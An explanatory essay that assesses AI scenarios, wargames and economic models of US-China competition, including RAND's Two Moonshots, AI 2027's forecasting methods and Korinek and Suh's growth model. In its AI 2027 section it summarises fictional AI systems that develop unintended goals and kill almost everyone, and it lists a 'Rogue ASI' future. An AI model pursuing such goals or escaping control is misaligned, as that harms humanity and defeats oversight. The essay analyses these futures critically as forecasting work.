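# How Reliable Are Scenarios and Wargames About AI and US-China Competition?

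## What are AI scenarios and wargames, and what would make them reliable?

AI scenarios and wargames are ways of thinking through how the development of very advanced AI might go, most often with the United States and China as rivals. A scenario is a written account of one possible future. A wargame gives people roles, such as a president's advisers or the heads of an AI company, and has them decide what to do. In one exercise by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, the players act as officials at a simulated White House meeting. They learn from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party plans to spend US$200 billion on a programme to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months, and they have to advise the president on how to respond. In the second turn, they hear that a leading American AI company believes it has already reached that goal and wants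 direct government support.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of this exercise, which RAND calls Two Moonshots. Players argued for aggressive measures if they thought the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain an important advantage. Players more worried about the technology itself were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has now run hundreds of simulations of this kind.

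It is less clear what a policymaker can conclude from them. The Chinese plan and its 12-month deadline were the designers' assumptions. The split between the players did occur during the exercise, but an argument among six groups of people does not show whether the first country to build such a system would actually keep its lead.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* defines it more strictly, as a system that can do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. In Two Moonshots, the players' views of how much time they had left to act depended partly on which definition each had in mind.

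Most arguments about an AI race concern what the winner would get. First-mover advantage is the benefit, lasting or brief, that a state gains by reaching some level of AI before its rival. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could dominate everyone else. Takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up because AI does much of the AI research. If takeoff is fast, a lead of a few months might grow into a decisive one, so the takeoff speed assumed in a scenario can strongly affect its outcome.

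A forecast gives a probability or a date for a future event and can be checked later. A scenario connects a series of events into one possible future, which its authors may or may not think likely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes scenario planning as preparation for futures that are plausible but not necessarily probable. A scenario can therefore still be useful if it doesn't come true. But if its authors attached dates and probabilities to its events, those are forecasts that readers can score.

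People who run wargames disagree about what counts as one. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, adopts game designer Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a model of warfare, without real forces, in which the decisions of players on opposing sides affect events and those events affect their decisions in turn. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, include any reality-based decision-making game with at least one human player, even if it has no war or enemy. Exercises about AI often fit only this broader definition. In Two Moonshots, for example, everyone plays an American official and every group gets the same news in the second turn, so the players' decisions shape the advice they give but not what China does.

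A tabletop exercise is a short wargame built around discussion, usually lasting a few hours. Full military games can run for more than a week and take a year to plan. The facilitator is the person who runs the game. Adjudication means deciding what the players' actions lead to, such as whether a team that orders the theft of a rival's AI model succeeds. In a typical military game, a team of experts debates each engagement and sometimes throws dice, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website. In a "matrix game", the players or the facilitator list reasons why an action would or would not work. In a small tabletop exercise, the facilitator may simply decide the outcome.

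### Where the methods come from

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, was among the pioneers of scenario analysis in the 1960s. The method became famous through the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which was already using scenarios when the 1973 oil crisis began and, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, came through it much better than its competitors. Two articles published in 1985 by Pierre Wack, one of Shell's planners, helped spread the method among businesses. Shell's story is weak evidence for the method because it concerns one company and one shock, and a firm misled by its scenarios would have had little reason to write articles about them.

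Political wargames developed at RAND in the 1950s, where the mathematics and social science departments built competing versions of a "Cold War Game". The mathematicians wanted quantities and rules, while the social scientists saw statecraft as closer to an art and wanted to study how people use intuition and judgement. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery 2021), the mathematical approach, with its game theory and economic models of deterrence, came to dominate Cold War thinking. The social scientists' approach survived in open-ended games, where players may try anything that would be possible in real life. Most tabletop exercises, including those on AI, work this way.

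By 1964 the Pentagon was playing such games with very senior officials. In its Sigma series, on the war in Vietnam, a working group of generals, colonels and senior civilians met daily for two weeks and sent recommendations to a simulated cabinet. An account from the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, lists the Air Force chief of staff, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's national security adviser among the participants. Some of the players would therefore be making the real decisions. It is harder to bring the real decision-makers into a game about AGI. According to Rich Girven of RAND, who wrote in October 2025 about 52 runs of nine AGI scenarios, the players included researchers, technologists and industry leaders as well as policymakers.

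### Four kinds of policy game

Elizabeth Bartels, who studies game design, sorted policy games into four types in a 2020 dissertation. In Hogan and Brennen's summary, the types depend on whether the aim is to understand a problem or to do something about it, and whether research on the problem is at an early or a mature stage.

| Type | Aim and stage | What happens in the game | What the result can show |
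|---|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Understand, early | Experts set out how they think a problem works and how it may develop | What informed people believe, and where they differ |
| Alternative conditions | Understand, mature | Players face comparable decisions under different conditions | Whether a change in conditions changes the decisions |
| Innovation | Act, early | Players look for options that break with the status quo | New options, not yet tested |
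| Evaluation | Act, mature | Designers judge the players' actions against a standard | Where a plan or a team falls short of that standard |

None of the four yields the probability of an event. A system exploration game about a Chinese AGI programme would show what experts think, and they could all be wrong. An innovation game might produce a clever form of agreement between Washington and Beijing without giving any reason to think Beijing would sign it.

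The alternative conditions type comes closest to an experiment, and Hogan and Brennen ran a small automated version of one. They had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear-armed countries in a dispute over a province. They changed only the leaders' written personalities and ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out once between two doves, 4 times between a dove and a hawk, and 14 times between two hawks. A single game could not have isolated the effect of personality. But the hawks were instructed to pursue their aims even if that meant starting a war, so much of the result was built into the instructions. Hogan and Brennen also warn against putting much trust in the raw frequencies.

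The type of game should depend on what its sponsor wants to know. Bartels made this point to officials in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, explaining that broad questions tend to produce topics for further study, focused questions tend to produce specific hypotheses, and someone who needs a number should use another method.

### What kind of knowledge a game produces

Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, considers a belief about the world valid if it matches the world well enough to help someone solve a problem. He borrows a scale from another wargamer, John Hanley, that ranks problems by how much about them is unknown. The scale starts with engineering problems, where all the elements are known, followed by problems with an element of chance and then problems where an opponent is free to choose. It ends with what Hanley calls structural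 indeterminacy, where people understand important parts of a problem so poorly that they cannot state it in the terms used for the other kinds. Rubel argues that gaming may be the only tool available for these problems.

A race to AGI is at the far end. The players in Two Moonshots could not tell whether China's timetable was realistic or whether the American company's claim was true, and they disagreed about how valuable AGI would be to whoever had it.

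Rubel then argues that a loosely structured tool applied to a loosely structured problem gives loosely structured knowledge. The lessons of a wargame hold only under conditions that nobody can fully list, and people must use judgement in applying them. Nobody can be as confident in them as an engineer can be about the load on a bridge, or put a margin of error on them as a pollster can with a survey. Rubel calls such knowledge "indicative". A game can point to possibilities, and to links between cause and effect that may exist. In his view, it can never be truly predictive, because thousands of small accidents beyond any decision maker's control also shape events.

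Some results of a wargame are false and come from the way the game itself works. Rubel calls these "artifacts". For example, an umpire may read from the wrong table. Players also tend to take more risks than they would in life, since nobody dies and nothing follows the last move. In Cold War games, American players kept losing their amphibious ships because they had left them in exposed positions.

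Rubel's most instructive case is a large Naval War College game he watched in 2000, which was about fast decisions by commanders linked through computer networks. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressured them into quick, aggressive choices. Those choices let the commanders strike first and win overwhelmingly. The official assessment praised the speed of networked command. Rubel thinks the game could not support that conclusion, because no real government would have cleared the way for the commanders so readily. A game about AI could easily have the same fault. If the facilitator has a president approve emergency powers for an AI laboratory in ten minutes, the players may conclude that moving fast works.

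The reliability of a wargame depends heavily on adjudication, the way its results are decided. In what Rubel calls a rigidly assessed game, fixed rules decide every result, and if the rules represent reality well, an analyst can work backwards from the outcome to look for its causes. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide, and they may invent plausible events to create a situation that the players need to practise handling. Such games are good for finding flaws in a plan, but they cannot show who would win. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Intelligence Rising, their tabletop game about an AI race, required significant on-the-spot judgement from the facilitator. By Rubel's argument, the winner of one of its races is therefore weak evidence about who would win a real one.

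### Three meanings of "reliable"

When people ask whether an exercise is reliable, they may be asking whether it predicts events accurately, gives similar results when repeated, or helps with a decision. An exercise can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

Predictive validity is how well a method's outputs match what later happens. Measuring it requires comparing many outputs with many events, as a few researchers have done by comparing role-play outcomes with real conflicts. Wargamers mostly disclaim it. The Hoover Institution, for example, holds that games do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can help explain how and why an outcome came about. Wargamers also use "validity" in another sense. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a report by a working group of experienced practitioners, lists conditions for a valid game: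 the sponsor's aims suit a game and drive the design, the players follow that design, the reporting is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. The report adds that these conditions are not sufficient, and a game could meet all of them even if its results bore no relation to later events.

Analysts can check games even if they take a modest view of what games can show. An article in War on the Rocks suggests treating a game's result as a hypothesis. If the player representing a rival country makes a surprising move, analysts can search that country's doctrine and past behaviour for signs that it would do the same. RAND's games on the defence of the Baltic states began with a series played by different people under different conditions, and more detailed studies of particular military capabilities followed.

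Repeatability is how consistently an exercise gives the same result when the players or facilitator change. Chance alone can change the result. Rubel describes a classroom game in which a weak fleet scored a hit only on a one or a two from a ten-sided die, and rolled five hits in a row. The probability of that is about 3 in 10,000 (0.2 to the fifth power). Across a thousand runs, the result would have stood out as an outlier, but most wargames are played only once.

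Rubel advises against trying to make up for this by counting what happened across many different games. He imagines two games in which several ships of one new type are sunk. In the first, the umpires were testing the ships' defences, while in the second they sank the ships on purpose to see how headquarters handled the reports. Adding up the losses would give a meaningless figure. He also recalls a military organisation that gave more weight to a finding the more often it came up, even though the same senior experts attended game after game and repeated the same opinions. The Hoover Institution, by contrast, wants more analysis of patterns across games. The two positions are compatible if designers plan a series for comparison from the start, with the same scenario and the same rules. Even then, agreement between runs doesn't prove the results are accurate, because a game with a mistaken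 rule will produce the same mistake every time.

An exercise is useful if it helps someone make better decisions, which it can do even when its predictions are completely wrong. In a homeland security game that Rubel describes, officers of a state emergency agency discovered that they would have to formally request federal help in a disaster, when they had expected it to arrive automatically. If the disaster in the game had never happened, or a quite different one had, the game would have been worthless as a forecast, but the officers would still have known to request help.

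A game can also anticipate events and still have little effect on decisions. Dougherty points out in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* that several prominent pandemic exercises before COVID-19 anticipated both the course of events and the government's difficulties with uncanny accuracy, but did little to guide the response. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet gamed their own plan, and someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were attacking the island. The planners let the question drop. Their plan relied on surprise, and they had no time to write another. Rubel thinks the game should at least have led them to search that part of the ocean more thoroughly.

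Downes-Martin and colleagues say the opposite of a good wargame is one that looks valid and leads a decision maker into a bad choice. They take three risk factors from studies of scientific fraud and say all three are present in wargaming: the researchers think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce a result exactly. Among other remedies, they recommend that sponsors and others with a stake in the result play the enemy, and never play their own side or adjudicate.

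## How do forecasters write a scenario of rapid AI development?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that is also a forecast. It tells a story with dated events, starting in mid-2025 and reaching superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, by December 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call the story their best guess and say their goal is predictive accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit forecasting group. He wrote the content with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote it to make it more engaging.

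The authors published a lot about their methods, so readers can see which parts of the story come from data, which come from a model and which come from the authors' own judgment.

### How the authors built the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period of AI 2027, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and wrote the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, "many times" according to the PDF edition. The process took more than a year.

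Alongside the story they published forecasts on five subjects: computing power, the timeline to automated coding, the speed of takeoff, the goals AI systems might develop, and security at AI companies. The story was only partly based on these forecasts. Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that the computing forecast came early and went more or less straight into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Moving the story to 2028, or making takeoff twice as slow, would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes, though the takeoff forecast did influence the spacing of the milestones.

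The timelines model isn't an independent check on the 2027 date. Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was already 2027 when the writing began in 2024, and people on the same small team chose most of the model's inputs. Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that more training on such tasks might be enough. Lifland's own estimate did move earlier after he worked on the model.

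Many details were not based on a forecast. To decide what the AI systems in the story would want, the authors listed several hypotheses and chose the one they found most likely. Lifland recalls giving it perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The authors also couldn't just write down the most likely event for every month. If a shocking event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland suspects the finished story has too few shocks.

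The scenario also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. (The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page instead lists "more than a dozen" exercises behind the story and over 30 in all.) The exercise begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that can replace its programmers and China has stolen a copy. The team chose that point because it regards it as the last one in the story that is anywhere near a robust prediction. Players had to accept this starting point, so the games could suggest what governments might do next but couldn't test whether the world would get there.

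### From automated coding to the White House

Most of the plot follows from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, using AI to speed up its own research. In early 2026, its progress on algorithms is 50% faster than it would be without AI. By January 2027, a system called Agent-2 makes progress three times as fast as it would be without AI. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because extra programming brings diminishing returns and other parts of research become bottlenecks. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

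Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal a model perhaps only once before OpenBrain tightens its security, so China's leaders pass up Agent-1 and wait for something better. In February 2027 their spies steal Agent-2, using an insider's credentials to copy it in pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. The American president orders retaliatory cyberattacks, which do little immediate damage, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

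In October a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. The government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with the leading Chinese project only two months behind.

The authors had different kinds of support for each step.

| Step in the story | Main support |
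|---|---|
| Computing power keeps growing through 2026 | Data, extended as a trend |
| AI automates coding in March 2027 | Data on task length, extended by a model with estimated settings |
| Superintelligence follows nine months later | A takeoff model with estimated inputs |
| China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 | Technical analysis of how; judgement about when and whether |
| The White House sets up an oversight committee in October 2027 | Judgement, informed by tabletop exercises |

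The computing trend has the firmest basis. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and in the scenario, OpenBrain's new data centres can train a model with 10²⁸, 500 times as many. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because until then they could mostly extend existing trends in a straight line. After that, AI in the scenario starts to speed up its own development, so the trends are no longer straight.

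In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how quickly AI progress would accelerate, starting from the arrival in March 2027 of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. For each later milestone, they estimate how long human researchers would take to reach it, then shorten that time to allow for help from AI. Their median estimate for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about one year, with wide margins. Both parts of the estimate depend heavily on judgement because nobody had seen research automated to this degree. They think the changes they place in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, those changes would take five years, and a two-month gap between America and China would probably matter much less.

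The scenario's detailed account of servers and credentials makes it believable that China could steal a model, but it can't establish that Chinese leaders would order the theft in that month, or that it would work. One author later said it had been a toss-up whether China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. Whether China steals a model affects the rest of the scenario, because the theft keeps China close behind, and China's closeness is the main argument against stopping in October.

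The story then splits into two endings. In the one written first, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the second, OpenBrain slows down, switches to a safer design and keeps control of its AI. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors added this ending partly to work out what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were. They tried for some time to write a more robust version, in which humanity would still be safe if solving alignment took much longer than a few months, but they couldn't find political events that seemed realistic and would allow such a long pause.

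### The most likely year and the median year

In November 2025 the forecasters added a note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings". When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode). Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened, were somewhat later.

The two can easily differ. Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of some AI milestone:

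| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031 | 7% | 70% |
| Later, spread thinly over decades | 30% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2027 (the mode), but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029 (the median). A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there was a 70% chance that the milestone would come later. Forecasts of new technology are often lopsided in this way, because an invention can't arrive before today but can be delayed almost indefinitely.

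*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive. In one of its two models, Lifland's most likely year was 2027 and his median was December 2028. After allowing for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy, Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050, and Jurkovic's median was 2028.

Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated that superhuman coding would arrive in 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that they added about a year to their modelled estimate because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and AI companies might stumble or put other goals first. The models assume that several of these problems won't happen, including any government slowdown or major supply chain disruption.

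A story has to happen at a particular time, so using the mode is defensible. But the mode is a poor guide to how long a government has to prepare, and putting the year in the title made it easy to read as a deadline.

### The dispute over the growth curve

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler model extends a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and how often AI systems succeed at them. In early 2025 the best public model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this task length, called the "time horizon", was doubling every 4.5 months. They then estimated the time horizon an AI would need to replace the programmers at a leading company. Lifland's central estimate was 10 years of human work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's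 central estimate was a month and a half.

They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Exponential growth means that every doubling takes the same time, while superexponential growth means that each doubling is quicker than the last. In the original model, each superexponential doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a probability of 45% each, and put the remaining 10% on growth that slows down.

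A simplified calculation shows how much the choice matters. It uses only the central estimates, starts in March 2025, and leaves out AI's contribution to research and some smaller adjustments.

| Time horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |

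The blogger titotal published a long critique of the model in 2025. Its main technical objection was to this faster curve, on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the time horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. Suppose AI in March 2025 could manage only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones. That would delay Lifland's milestone by more than two years with steady doubling, but by less than four months on the faster curve. The model's date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

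Lifland replied that anyone who starts from a much shorter time horizon should also think superexponential growth less likely at that point. He also has a more basic reason to expect the curve to bend eventually. If AI becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks would require fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. These are reasonable arguments for an eventual bend, but they do not show that it begins before 2027 or that 10% is the right figure. Lifland accepts that the curve's shape is very hard to set, and told AXRP that this was one of the method's two biggest limitations, the other being that people disagree wildly about the time horizon needed.

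The team also conceded that a graph they had shared on social media did not closely represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth and agreed that their second model might be better without the benchmark it starts from.

That second model begins when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about eight hours. It then adds time for each gap between those tasks and real work at an AI company, such as handling large codebases or working without constant feedback. The forecasters often disagreed about the size of these gaps. For the feedback gap, Jurkovic estimated 3 months of progress at the 2024 rate, Lifland 6 and FutureSearch 18. Lifland made his estimate by multiplying several guesses together with a chatbot's help. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects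 that forecasters have a poor record with this method, because they keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. *Comments on AI 2027* replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real programming work, but grants that people once made a similar mistake about chess.

Lifland revised both models in May 2025 after suggestions from Peter Johnson. The first model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the second's moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The biggest cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. He also made superexponential growth more likely at longer time horizons, instead of fixing its probability at the start. In December 2025 the team disclosed a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way and made the median about nine months too early. The same month they replaced both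 models with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later, in large part because the team now expected less help from AI before that point.

The story's date therefore depended on settings that nobody could measure at the time. Lifland and Jurkovic now acknowledge this in a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. This doesn't rule out automated coding in 2027, and the original forecasts already had wide ranges.

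### Scenarios that are not predictions

In July 2026 the AI Futures team published another long scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), with a different purpose. Its Plan A is "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The plan is a recommendation, so governments' failure to follow it would not prove it wrong. A critic would have to argue that its steps wouldn't work, or that no government could be persuaded to take them. But the authors think the plan is plausible enough to aim for, and the plan's claim about 2030 is a forecast.

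Other groups write several futures and decline to say which is most likely. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers European policymakers five scenarios with two endings each. They range from a "Plateau", in which developers run short of good data and AI is limited to useful but narrow products, to a rapid takeoff. The Plateau ends either with cheap, modest AI spreading widely and society adapting, or with hackers removing the safeguards from a freely available model and causing a wave of cyberattacks.

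To choose these futures, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important and reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into about ten groups, and revised the resulting stories using comments from 20 experts.

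This looks more systematic than asking "what happens next?", but the team still relies on judgement when it discards combinations. It ruled out an all-out US-China race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not give AI such high priority without the rapid gains that automation would bring. *AI 2027*, by contrast, depicts an early start on at least one side. In its story, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, when AI is making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only 50% faster. The Centre also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not think these futures unlikely, but it found misuse more relevant to policy. The number of bad endings in the set therefore does not indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

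A Canadian exercise used fewer variables and selected more openly for danger. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report on a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a policy institute, and the Privy Council Office, the government department that supports the prime minister. The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, which makes 30 possible futures. They picked five, mainly to draw attention to extreme and neglected risks:

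- **AI Stall:** progress almost stops, but existing systems spread.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI advances quickly but has not reached AGI by 2030.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more actors control superintelligent systems.
- **Hyperpower:** one actor controls the only superintelligence.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody can control the superintelligence that exists.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, at least if it arrives soon. They included two futures that depend on human control because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. They also included the stall, which they call highly unrealistic, to mark the lower limit of what might happen. RAND's 2025 set of AGI futures likewise presents several possibilities, including one called "Cold War 2".

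These projects overlap despite their different formats. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cass-Beggs and da Mota were among the 20 experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre also used computing projections from *AI 2027* as an upper bound for its own. All three groups take seriously the idea that AI will soon automate AI research, partly because they have been talking to each other.

### One detailed story or several outlines

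Forecasters who write a detailed story have to explain how one event leads to the next. Those who choose from a table of possible futures can select an international agreement before working out how it would come about. The *AI 2027* team found out how hard it was to write a convincing long pause only because they had to write the events leading up to it. The Centre for Future Generations partly explained how its chosen futures would come about by writing them out year by year. In its diplomatic scenario, a major AI incident slows the race. Lifland also thinks that a story reaches more people than an abstract argument and makes the subject feel more urgent.

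Each added detail makes the exact story less likely, though it may make the story more convincing. Detail also makes the story hard to update. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved later by the time *AI 2027* came out, but the story kept its earlier dates. And a government that prepared only for this story would have no plan if AI progress levelled off or China never stole a model.

A set of outlines protects better against that mistake. An official can ask whether a proposed policy, such as limits on open models, would make sense in the Plateau as well as in an arms race. But without probabilities, the official can't tell how much to spend on preparing for each future, and may give a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. Outlines are also hard to check against events. A reader can check *AI 2027* month by month and list anything it got wrong, but a set of futures that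 runs from stagnation to rogue superintelligence will almost certainly include something that resembles what happens, even if it was written with little understanding of AI.

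## How do economists and game theorists model a US-China race?

Economists and game theorists use equations instead of stories, so anyone who enters the same numbers gets the same answer, which a wargame can't guarantee. A critic can also change one assumption and see how much the answer changes. Economists use growth models to estimate how much AI that can do human work would add to output, and how much of that gain would go to workers. Game theorists assume a prize such as this added output and work out whether two rival governments would race for it. A modest change in the size of the prize can turn a stable truce into a race, and economists disagree widely about its size.

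### How automation changes output and wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured as the computing a machine needs for each one. Walking over rough ground takes far more computing than adding up a spreadsheet, although people find it easy. In the model, people can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises at a rate Korinek and Suh set in advance. Machines count as capital, along with factories and power plants.

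The economy needs some of every task, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output and pay high wages. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. Investment also raises wages, because more machines make those remaining tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

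With Korinek and Suh's settings, output is 0.5 ÷ [a²/K + (1 − a)²/L] as long as labour is scarce. Here a is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of capital, and L is the supply of labour, which they set at 1. Once machines can do every task, output is 0.5 × (K + L). The wage is the output that one more unit of labour would add. The first row below is their starting point, where workers receive 66% of output, and the other rows apply the same formulas to different amounts of automation and capital.

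| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 2.54 | 1.17 |
| 70% | 9.2 | 3.49 | 2.19 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 5.10 | 0.50 |

If machines learn to do more tasks but nobody builds more of them, output rises and wages fall. When machines can do 70% of tasks, doubling the capital more than offsets the fall in wages. At full automation, doubling it doesn't raise wages, because a worker is then just a substitute for a machine. With the original capital, wages fall to their full-automation level once machines can do 82% of tasks.

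If there is a limit to how complex tasks can be, perhaps because the human brain can only compute so much, machines eventually automate every task and wages collapse, however much people save. But if enough harder tasks always remain, wages can rise forever.

Korinek and Suh simulated four cases. In "business as usual", machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages grow at roughly the familiar 2% a year. They also tried full automation within 20 years and within five, the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In both cases, output growth eventually reaches 18% a year and wages collapse. In the faster case, the collapse comes after about three years. In the fourth simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse there too, then start to recover around the ninth year, when capital has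 caught up.

The 18% is calculated from four parameters, not measured from anything AI has done. It equals the yearly output of a unit of capital (0.50), minus the rate at which people discount the future (0.04), minus wear and tear (0.10), all divided by 2, a parameter for how people spread their consumption over time. If a unit of capital produced only 0.30 a year, the result would be 8%.

Adding other features to the model can change the results a lot. If minerals or land, which nobody can make more of, account for a tenth of production, wages peak after about 10 years and growth eventually stops, even in the business-as-usual scenario. If machines also automate research, wages can benefit too, and output may take off without limit. Society could also reserve jobs such as priest and judge for people, which would keep labour scarce. Korinek's main lesson in *Economic Policy Challenges for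 the Age of AI* (2024) is that economic policy has to be adaptable because the scenarios differ so starkly.

### What happens when investment drives the speed of AI

Korinek and Suh fix the speed of automation in advance. In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, that speed depends on how much the world spends on chips and on research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient. Some of the resulting computing power goes into training AI, and over a wide range, each tenfold increase in that amount makes the same additional share of tasks automatable. The rest runs "digital workers" that produce output alongside people and machinery. Part of that output is reinvested in chips and research.

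*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) also treats tasks as complements, so the ones AI can't do hold back growth. Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how little this mattered in the simulations. With the default settings, world growth, which has recently averaged about 3% a year, can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors fear that AI may never get beyond 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other work. Growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

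The default settings also put growth in 2027 at 23%, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The same settings put the ideal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate project, which was enormous for its time. With the first two brakes on, the model still initially puts about 15% of world output into AI. Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations, including future regulation and the possibility that investors see something the model leaves out, but they can't say which is the main one. They treat the result as at least some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm that AI development might do.

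The value of that evidence depends on why the gap is so large. The huge investment also helps produce the rapid growth, so if the model is wrong about one, it is probably wrong about the other. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) advises against treating the results as precise predictions. It points out that the model overstates growth by letting AI replace people in every task without needing robots, and understates it by leaving out progress in other technologies. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* still lists calibration with real-world data as future work.

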